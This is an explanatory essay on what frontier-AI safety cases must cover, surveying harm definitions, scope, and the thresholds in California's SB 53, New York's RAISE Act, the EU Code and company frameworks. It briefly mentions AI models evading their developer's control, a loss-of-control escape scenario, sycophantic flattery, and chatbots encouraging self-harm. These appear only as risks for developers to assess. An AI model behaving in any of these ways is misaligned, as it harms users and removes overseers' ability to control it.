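# What an AI safety case must cover and prove

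## What a safety case is and what its scope means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases for regulators, who use them to decide whether to allow operation. Since 2024, researchers, a British government institute and some developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability.

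Safety cases do not transfer easily from other industries to AI. Everyone agrees that the safety case for an oil platform has to deal with fire. There is no such agreement about a model that can write software, answer medical questions and do part of an office worker's job. Some people want its developer to show that it will not contribute to thousands of deaths. Others think the developer should give at least as much attention to more likely harms, such as job loss. Evidence that would satisfy one side may be of no use to the other, so what the case has to cover matters a good deal, even before anyone asks whether it succeeds.

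### The definition and its four parts

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard that the Ministry writes into contracts with its suppliers. Under its definition, the argument and the evidence behind it must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and must show that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. So a safety case for a helicopter covers only its use for particular jobs in particular conditions.

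Only an "accountable person", someone with the authority to make safety decisions, can declare the risk acceptable; the contractor who builds the case cannot. Safety engineers often use the term "duty holder" for whoever is answerable for controlling a risk and accepting what remains of it. The Ministry also requires diverse evidence, so that an error in one test does not invalidate the whole argument. It requires engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, which is evidence that could refute a safety claim, so a contractor may not run only the tests that the system is sure to pass.

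*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It gives an example of each for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. This model resembles an ordinary chat assistant.

The scope describes the model's size and training, users' access, and the safeguards, which here include an automated monitor that flags suspected usage policy violations to a member of staff. It also includes the conditions under which the case lapses. Because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected improvement from that source, plus a set amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

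The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. This is an acceptance criterion, a level of risk below which the system counts as safe enough. Choosing that level is a separate problem. Buhl and colleagues expect looser objectives to be enough for early cases, such as a qualitative objective or a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability used as a proxy for a level of risk.

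The argument connects the evidence to the objective. In the sketch, the argument is that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. For this to work, the developer must identify every capability that could lead to deaths on that scale, such as skill with biological weapons. If one is missing, the case fails however well the tests went. The developer must then set a red line for each capability, give reasons to think that a model below the line cannot cause the harm, and show that this model is below all the lines. A reviewer can object that these claims together do not show that the objective is met, or that the evidence for one of them is weak.

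The evidence consists of:

- a report on how the developer searched for risks
- the results of consulting experts about where to draw the red lines
- test results, together with the script that produced them
- a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the model misbehave
- a forecast of how far its abilities will grow after release

The tests mostly provide evidence on whether the model is below the lines. Whether the lines are in the right place depends more on expert judgement and on threat modelling (working out step by step how a harm could happen), and Buhl and colleagues describe the techniques for this as early-stage. They offer the whole sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. They also doubt that inability arguments can last. Once models have the dangerous capabilities, a developer has to argue that safeguards hold, or that the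 model reliably does not cause the harm it could cause.

### Words for harm and risk

Safety engineers already have a shared vocabulary for this. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. Its terms apply to small harms as well as large ones, but they are easier to follow in a small case, such as a user asking the chat model how much of a medicine to take.

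| Term | Meaning in the ISO/IEC guide | With the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | The user falls ill from an overdose |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model sometimes gets doses wrong |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The model gives this user a wrong dose |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely such overdoses are, together with how serious they are |
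| Residual risk | The risk that remains after measures to reduce it | The overdoses still to be expected after the developer has trained the model to refer such questions to a pharmacist |

The probability in the fourth row depends on how many people face the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A safeguard can act on any of these. In the medicine example, they are how many users ask about doses, how often the answer is wrong, and how often the user checks the packet first.

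ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safety case can therefore succeed even if some risk remains, but its author has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable by a standard that engineering alone cannot set.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply these terms to AI and find that researchers in the field have used them loosely. Their example is goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that differs from the one they meant. Safety researchers generally accept that this is a hazard. The paper asks whether it becomes a hazardous event only when the damage runs into billions of dollars, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, neither is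 required. The size of a harm is part of its severity and doesn't affect whether something is a hazard. A developer may still decide to leave smaller harms out of a safety case, but needs to justify that decision, because the definitions don't exclude them.

### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to that year's Nuclear Installations Act. The idea spread to other major hazards in Britain and Europe only after industrial accidents at Flixborough, England, in 1974 and Seveso, Italy, in 1976.

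The offshore oil industry came under safety case rules after a worse accident, the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a large North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the government accepted all the recommendations in his 1990 report, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1996). The resulting Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to an evaluation by the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Industries of this kind had previously followed specific design rules. Critics thought these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, according to Buhl and colleagues. Under a safety case regime, the company has to find the dangers itself and persuade somebody else that it has dealt with them.

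Safety cases entered frontier AI in 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. Much of the justification was that the method had worked in dangerous industries, so AI developers should use it too. Feakins and colleagues accept this conclusion but think the AI literature has weakened its own argument for it. They argue that if AI researchers adopt the name but leave out most of the methods, a good record in aviation or nuclear power is no evidence that safety cases will work for AI. Their main complaint is that researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a justification for releasing a finished model, whereas defence engineers begin at the concept stage, when they can still change the design. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry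 of Defence's guidance for its own projects, supports their account of defence practice.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They add that critics see safety cases as very hard to write or review well and as giving a false sense of assurance. This seems enough to justify trying the method on frontier AI, but it is not enough to justify trusting a case just because it has the right format.

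### Neighbouring documents, and a second meaning

Of the documents AI developers already publish, the safety framework is the closest to a safety case. It is a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits the company to certain safeguards when a model crosses one. A framework covers all the company's frontier models, while a safety case covers a single system. A developer can build a safety case on its framework, but Buhl and colleagues insist that it must show both that the model complies and why a model that complies is safe enough, which means defending the thresholds.

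A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, describing its test results and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably make inability arguments already, though only implicitly. Suppose the card for the chat model reports a low score on a test of biological knowledge. A safety case would also need to state what level of risk that score implies and justify the inference.

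An impact assessment surveys a project's likely effects on people or the environment. It can cover a wider range of effects than a safety case, such as those on jobs, privacy or fairness, and its author can complete it without concluding that the system is safe.

It is hard to establish whether any law in force in late 2026 requires a document called a safety case for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that EU law already obliged frontier developers to manage the risks of their systems, and proposed safety cases as one way for a regulator to check compliance. Two years later, Feakins and colleagues still found that frontier AI lacked the settled regulations and standards from which engineers in other industries derive their safety requirements. Neither remark is a survey of statutes. A document's contents also matter more than its title, and the obvious candidate for a near equivalent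 is the Safety and Security Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It comes close to a safety case to the extent that the developer must use it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated model and use, and not just to list tests and safeguards.

People also use "the AI safety case" to mean the argument, familiar from campaigns and policy papers, that AI is dangerous enough to need new laws. Its advocates argue that a whole technology, or its next few generations, is unsafe, whereas a developer making a safety case argues that one system is safe in one setting. Someone who asks whether "the safety case for AI" is convincing could mean either, and the two questions need separate answers.

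In safety engineering, a risk case is built around a system's dangers instead of its safety. One influential paper on AI suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside each safety case, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, cited the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the method's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They may be right about the history, but that doesn't settle whether risk cases would be useful for AI. They acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, and a risk case is one way to find events the developer missed.

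Below, "safety case" always means the developer's argument. The advocate's argument matters where lawmakers won't act on a warning until the people giving it prove the danger.

### What "scope" can mean

Disputes over the scope of AI safety cases are often confused because "scope" can mean the harms that count, the scenarios the developer must consider, or the system, setting and period for which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues use the word only for the system, setting and period. They include the choice of harms in the objectives and address the scenarios in the arguments and evidence.

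If the developer of the chat model counts only events with a thousand or more deaths as harms, wrong doses that kill people one at a time fall outside the safety case, even if they kill more people in total. A safety case does not have to be this narrow. Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks because companies' existing frameworks do, but they note that safety cases could address other risks too. The older standards set no minimum number of victims. The UK Ministry of Defence counts any adverse impact on people, including psychological injury, and ISO/IEC also count damage to property and the environment.

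Scenarios are a separate choice, because a single harm can come about in many ways. Somebody might die of poisoning after asking the chat model an honest question about a medicine, or because a poisoner had learned how to get past the safeguards. The developer would need different evidence for each. The UK Ministry of Defence expects its contractors to analyse all credible causes of a hazard, and accepts a justified qualitative estimate of a reasonable worst case when the risk cannot be quantified. A contractor can more or less do this for a pump, but Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually for a general-purpose model on open release.

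A safety case covers a particular system, setting and period. A case for the chat model on the company's own servers does not apply to the same model once its weights are published, because anyone running a copy could leave out the monitor. A two-year case gives no assurance about the third year. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write cases for specific applications instead of general release, although developers have a commercial interest in wider cases, which would let more people use the systems.

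A developer might also try to narrow the safety case by declaring some uses, such as medical diagnosis, out of scope. But Buhl and colleagues say the case may then need to explain how the developer will prevent those uses. ISO/IEC likewise ask designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. For example, people will ask a chat assistant about their symptoms even if the terms of service forbid it.

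The debate over whether a safety case should cover worst cases or job loss confuses two of these questions, namely which harms to cover and which scenarios to plan for. Job loss is a harm that has its own worst cases, such as an industry shedding most of its staff within a year. Anyone who wants a safety case to cover job loss must still specify how severe and sudden a loss the developer should plan for, and anyone who wants it to cover the worst case must specify which harm they mean.

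## Which outcomes count as harm

People who write about AI safety have proposed different changes to the ISO/IEC definition of harm, which covers injuries and damage. Some would add emotional distress, others would also add discrimination and damage to democracy, and others would count only catastrophes. The definition that the chat model's developer chooses determines whether the safety case covers a user who becomes depressed or a job applicant whom the model ranks unfairly.

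### The competing definitions

Safety engineering developed around machines that could burn, crush or poison people, so it concentrated on physical harm and only later added pollution and other environmental damage. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper from the University of York, gives three reasons why the physical definition lasted so long. Hardly anyone disputes that injuries are bad, inspectors can observe and count them, and older machines could do few other kinds of damage.

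The safety tradition has always included some psychological harm, though. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard counts psychological injury, and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) places trauma and other severe psychological damage within the older meaning of safety. Engineers have usually studied milder mental strain because it leads to accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display distracts a pilot. Fearnley and colleagues want to prevent psychological harm for its own sake. They define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes brief frustration as well as serious mental illness.

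A wider definition adds systemic harm, or harm to institutions, markets or social groups that arises from the combined effect of many uses and actors. (EU law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.) Examples include racial bias in access to healthcare and the erosion of democratic norms. The British government took roughly this view in 2023, when its discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets alongside misuse and loss of control.

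Other people want a much narrower definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses the name "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), Albergotti reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, thinks that stopping AIs from killing everyone and getting banks' AIs to lend fairly are different projects that need different names. He may be right about the names, but a developer that accepts them could still have to explain how its model affects loans.

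The catastrophic view is wider than the traditional one in one respect. Extinction is physical harm on the largest possible scale, but people also fear that advanced AI could leave humanity alive without control over its future. Fearnley and Habli count that loss of control as a new kind of harm.

### The argument for stopping at psychological harm

Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked whether safety engineers could realistically widen their field to cover intangible harms with moral, social and economic effects. Both went on to co-author *Risk of What?*, where the answer is that engineers should widen it part of the way. The argument runs:

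1. AI systems cause serious harm that is not physical.
2. Safety engineers can adapt their methods to psychological harm.
3. They cannot adapt them to systemic harm, because current methods do not allow them to identify, analyse and evaluate the risk of it.
4. A safety assessment should therefore cover physical and psychological harm, and leave systemic harm to the wider field of AI ethics.

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Google's Gemini chatbot told a user who had asked about grandparents to "please die". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested three chatbots with prompts that included eating-disorder slang, and the chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of the prompts. These examples of bad output don't show how many readers came to harm, and the Center's prompts were likely to draw out such answers. Megan Garcia made a more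 serious allegation in her 2024 lawsuit against Character.ai, that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company denied it.

Fearnley and colleagues also cite research linking social media to depression and disordered eating. They treat it as a precedent because lawmakers responded by making psychological harm a safety matter. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological. So the first premise seems true, but a safety case must also establish how often the harm occurs, and none of this evidence shows how often AI causes it.

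For the second premise, Fearnley and colleagues work through a bow-tie diagram, a standard way of mapping the causes and consequences of an unwanted event. They put toxic chatbot output in the middle. The left side shows causes, such as too little monitoring by the developer, and measures to block them, such as adversarial testing. The right side shows consequences, from minor upset to serious psychological harm, and measures that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a user can interact with the system.

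Engineers can draw this diagram, but to estimate risk from it, they also need to know how often toxic output causes serious distress and how much the cap helps. *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument* (Zeelenberg and Kogler, 2025) describes two obstacles: psychological harm is difficult to assess objectively, which leaves room for fraud, and it is so unpredictable in other people that preventing it is virtually impossible. The point about prediction seems too strong. A carmaker can't predict which driver will crash, but it can still estimate crash rates and fit airbags.

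Measurement is a more serious difficulty, because Fearnley and colleagues set such a low threshold for psychological harm. They reply that a system can cause some distress and still be safe, as long as the risk is acceptable. This is consistent, but someone must still decide how much frustration is acceptable and how to weigh it against a suicide.

The third premise separates psychological from systemic harm. Systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and they depend on political decisions, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system. Testing a model's outputs will not reveal whether it will erode trust in elections over ten years. Researchers can still ask experts for their judgement. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts judged, among other things, how severe the harms might be. But judgements about AI in general tell a developer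 little about one model.

Some harms that Fearnley and colleagues call systemic can be tested for. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding small groups that a classifier may treat unfairly. Engineers score each data sample by how common it is, since the model is more likely to misclassify unusual ones. They then look for what the unusual samples have in common and collect or generate more data of that kind.

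The third premise also applies to harms that hardly anyone would exclude. A scenario in which an AI system escapes human control also rests on speculative assumptions, and its outcome depends on how governments and companies behave. Fearnley and colleagues would presumably include it, because people would die. If that scenario is included despite being hard to analyze, difficulty alone cannot justify excluding systemic harm.

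Those who want a narrow definition of harm also argue that a broad one would make safety engineers responsible for everything. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti points to the American workplace safety regulator, which has no duty to prevent discrimination or look after workers who lose their jobs. This is a good argument for dividing up the work, but it is weaker for harms that no other body has taken on, because leaving them out of the safety case may mean that nobody examines them.

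### Putting ethics inside the safety case

*The BIG Argument* shares three authors with *Risk of What?* but seems at first to contradict it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The method puts an ethical argument at the top of the safety case, above the arguments about the system and about the AI model inside it.

The ethical argument draws on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Its main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. To support this, the developer must show, among other things, that no group bears risks without benefiting and that using the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

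Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people with physical disabilities dress at home. To do this safely, the robot has to monitor its user while they are partly undressed. If the safety case covered only injuries, the developer could justify almost any amount of monitoring. Including privacy and dignity requires the developer to defend the trade-off between them and physical safety.

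The two papers are compatible if "safety" means protection from physical and psychological harm, and the safety case is a larger argument that weighs safety against other values. Fearnley and colleagues assign social, political and economic harms to "ethical AI", for which they consider safety necessary but not sufficient. Whether systemic harms are classed under safety or ethics, the developer still needs evidence for claims about them, such as the claim that a system does not entrench inequality, and this remains difficult in practice. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. They offer templates and call for case studies on actual AI systems.

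General-purpose models make it harder to say who will benefit and who will bear the risk. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. Unlike the developer of the dressing robot, the developer of the chat model can only guess who will be affected, because it doesn't know most of the model's uses. The BIG argument therefore seems to suit a hospital or an employer that deploys a model better than the company that trained it.

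### The general and catastrophic conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject any boundary between social and catastrophic harms. They prefer the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They think a definition should explain what existing safety research has in common, and that adopting it should help to reduce harm.

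On the first point, they observe that a language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. Researchers who think only about bombs would miss this shared cause. On the second, they compare three research communities: one that ranks projects by how much harm each would prevent, one that counts only catastrophes, and one that accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first community to do best because the other two would automatically exclude some useful projects.

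In response to the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. Their reply depends on people being able to make that comparison. A small chance of disaster is hard to weigh against a large number of known harms, and researchers who favour what they can measure may neglect the disaster without meaning to. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could support the catastrophic restriction as a guard against that bias.

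Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is also about a research field. A field can cover every harm because nobody has to finish it, but a developer has to finish a safety case and defend its conclusion. So one can accept the Safety Conception and still want each safety case to cover a shorter list of harms. The Safety Conception also doesn't settle what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety researchers take for granted that a given outcome is harmful and that they can measure whether it has occurred.

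Fearnley and Habli examine what happens as the meaning of "safety" expands. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of ideas such as bullying and trauma. Horizontal creep adds new kinds of phenomena, which in AI they say include systemic injustice and existential risk. Vertical creep adds milder versions of phenomena already covered, such as low mood where engineers once counted only severe psychological damage.

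Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. Engineers who use a wider concept consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and how those ways interact. Fearnley and Habli think that safety cases may also become clearer, because authors can no longer assume that readers know which harms they mean. The drawbacks include quarrels between factions over whose harms count, and a word so broad that it means little. Companies may also engage in safetywashing, which is presenting an improvement in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. Safety cases become clearer only if authors list the harms they mean, because readers who are told only that a model is "safe" will each assume a different list.

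### Four tests for including a harm

Instead of admitting or excluding whole categories, a developer or a regulator can ask four questions about each harm:

- Is there an identifiable hazard in the system?
- Is there a causal path from the hazard to the harm that an engineer can describe and check?
- Is there a duty holder with enough control to reduce the risk?
- Is there a measure of severity, so that somebody can judge whether the risk is acceptable?

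These criteria follow from the terms used in safety engineering. An analysis needs a hazard and a causal path from it to harm. Estimating the risk also requires a measure of severity, and acting on the estimate requires a duty holder, the person or organisation responsible for managing the risk.

| Example | Hazard | Causal path | Duty holder | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Yes, its replies | Plausible, but hard to prove for one person | The company that runs it | Clear for injury and death |
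| Sycophancy | Depends on the conversation | Clear for some mistakes, vague for slow effects | The developer | Anything from nothing to death |
| Biased hiring tool | Yes, lower scores for one group | Short and testable | The developer and the employer | Lost jobs and pay |
| Sexual deepfake | Yes, the ability to make it | Short, through a malicious user | The developer, until it publishes the weights | Disputed for distress, but images are countable |
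| Market crash caused by similar agents | Only when many agents act together | Complicated | No single company | Clear in money |

The self-harm example is the easiest to include because suicide and self-injury are physical harms, so they count even if the definition leaves out psychological harm. It is hard to prove what caused one death, as the dispute over Character.ai shows, but a safety case is about risk across many users. The company can investigate that risk by testing how the chatbot answers people who describe suicidal thoughts. Including psychological harm matters for users who become isolated or depressed without injuring themselves.

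Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Praise for a bad poem does little damage, but agreement with a user's mistaken idea about a dose could kill someone. It makes more sense to treat sycophancy as a cause of several hazards than as a harm itself. On a bow-tie diagram, it would go on the left with the causes, and its severity would depend on the consequences on the right. The developer has some control over sycophancy because it decides how much training rewards users' approval. The slow effect of constant agreement on millions of people's judgement is much harder to include in a safety case, for the reasons that Fearnley and colleagues give about systemic harm.

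The hiring tool passes all four tests, although Fearnley and Habli classify algorithmic bias as a horizontal extension of safety. Suppose the tool gives women lower scores than men with the same qualifications. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and count how many women miss an interview. If only physical and psychological harms counted, the safety case would cover the rejected applicants' distress but not their main loss, the missed interview. A developer might still leave discrimination to employment law, but it should then state that it is excluding the harm because somebody else is handling it. The objection to systemic harm still applies to the tool's effect on inequality across the whole labour market.

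A sexual deepfake often harms someone other than the user. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm mainly by what users experience, although they also mention people whom faulty systems wrongly accused of debt. A safety case for an image generator would have to cover everyone whose photograph a user might upload. The user causes this harm deliberately, but ISO/IEC already ask designers to allow for foreseeable misuse. The developer can block such requests and test how often the blocks fail, but it loses most of that control if it publishes the weights. Measuring each victim's distress is open to the objection from Zeelenberg and Kogler. The developer could avoid that objection by counting the images and treating every one as serious, much as engineers treat every death as serious without measuring grief.

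The market crash could happen if many firms use trading agents built on the same model and all the agents sell after the same news. Each agent may be doing what its owner intended. This is partly a common mode failure, which McDermid and colleagues describe as several systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. No firm can see the others' agents, and an exchange or a financial regulator is in a better position to stop the selling. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) traces the causes of AI harm from data collection through to users and wider society, and warns that this spread of causes makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. The model's developer could still test how similarly copies of its model react to the same news, and make a limited claim about that in its safety case.

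The results do not follow the division into physical, psychological and systemic harm. Hiring bias does better on the tests than low mood. Loss of control over an advanced AI system would be extremely severe and has an obvious duty holder, but the later steps of its causal path are speculative. Harms that are easy to trace do better on the tests, but a harm that fails one test may be worse than one that passes them all. A developer who leaves a harm that fails a test out of the safety case should therefore name it and say who else could deal with it.

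### Who should decide the list

The developer knows most about the system, but it benefits from a short list of harms. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, a contractor cannot declare its own risks acceptable, and a developer that chooses which harms count has the same conflict of interest. Fearnley and Habli add that the choice is political because it affects which research gets money, whose expertise counts and what kinds of regulation governments pursue.

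Experts can help draw up the list of harms. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks, such as discrimination, privacy violations, misinformation and weapons development, into seven areas that a developer could use as a checklist. *AI Safety*, from the Stanford Center for Digital Health, describes a workshop where researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts discussed how to define and categorise the harms of chatbots. Exercises like these can turn up harms that a developer has overlooked, but they cannot settle how much weight to give to privacy or distress. Tolerable risk depends on society's values, which nobody chose these experts to represent.

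Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to take part in decisions about trade-offs. A general-purpose model affects almost everyone, so most of the participation would have to be through representatives. The best arrangement is probably for legislators or a regulator to set a minimum list of harms, as Parliament did for online platforms, and for developers to add any others they find in their own analysis. A list in law will tend to lag behind the technology. Governments acted on social media only after evidence of harm to young people had built up. The developers' additions could partly make up for this delay, provided that a regulator can reject a safety case for leaving out an obvious harm.

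## The harm thresholds in laws and company policies

The developer of the chat model could base its list of harms on existing laws and policies. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, the EU has a code of practice, and the largest developers have written their own policies. All of these documents limit the harms that a developer must assess, often by setting a minimum number of victims or amount of damage. A company that has already assessed one list of harms to comply with the law has little reason to use a longer one in its safety case, so these limits may determine what safety cases cover.

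### Two state laws and a European code

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

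- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same words. Its earlier version covered "critical harm", which Mondaq, a legal news site, summarised as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's figures and three causes. The amendment also added the single-incident requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*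 (2026). Under the New York act, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so losses from a stock market panic after a cyberattack would not count towards the $1 billion.

The EU's AI Act has no such figures. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. According to the definition quoted by Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy, that impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights, among other things.

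The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, turns this into a procedure. Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping systemic risks at an acceptable level. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. They must also look for other risks in the areas that the Act lists and judge whether each one meets the legal definition of a systemic risk.

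### The companies' own limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a much higher threshold. It concerns "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal pathway to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
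3. The harm would be severe by the definition above.
4. The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is felt immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI judged that three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed others, such as nuclear threats and the ability to replicate without human help, as subjects for research.

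A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The company's own threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money, even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only 200 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone who reads in a safety case that a model poses no "catastrophic risk" therefore needs to know which document's definition applies.

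The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is neither a tracked area nor a research area in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI does not yet have much of an assessment for it. The company sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

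Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June as a proposal to governments, separate from the policy it applies to its own models. Under the framework, developers would assess the risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

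In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill based on this proposal. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The government would have to go through a federal court, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the link to the June proposal.

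In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. One rival, the FRONTIER Act, was already before the House of Representatives. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the think tank Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

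| Document | Minimum severity | Causes or risks named | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Help with weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Foreseeable and material; single incident |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Same as SB 53; falls in share value do not count | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
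| EU Code of Practice | No figure; significant impact on the EU market | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; others that the developer finds | Specific to high-impact capabilities |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Plausible, measurable, net new, and immediate or irremediable |
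| Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* | "Significant" death, injury or damage, in line with SB 53 | Biological weapons; cyber operations; loss of control; automated research | Foreseeable and material |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading control | Foreseeable and imminent |

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion appear so often partly because these documents borrow from each other. California's legislators noted that the major developers already had voluntary frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic then took its definition from California. The agreement reflects what companies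 and legislators could both accept, and it is weak evidence that 50 is the right number.

### How a threshold works

A harm must meet several conditions to cross one of these thresholds. The first is severity, and both state laws count deaths, serious injuries and damage to property, including intangible property. Neither law defines "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a severe psychological breakdown would qualify.

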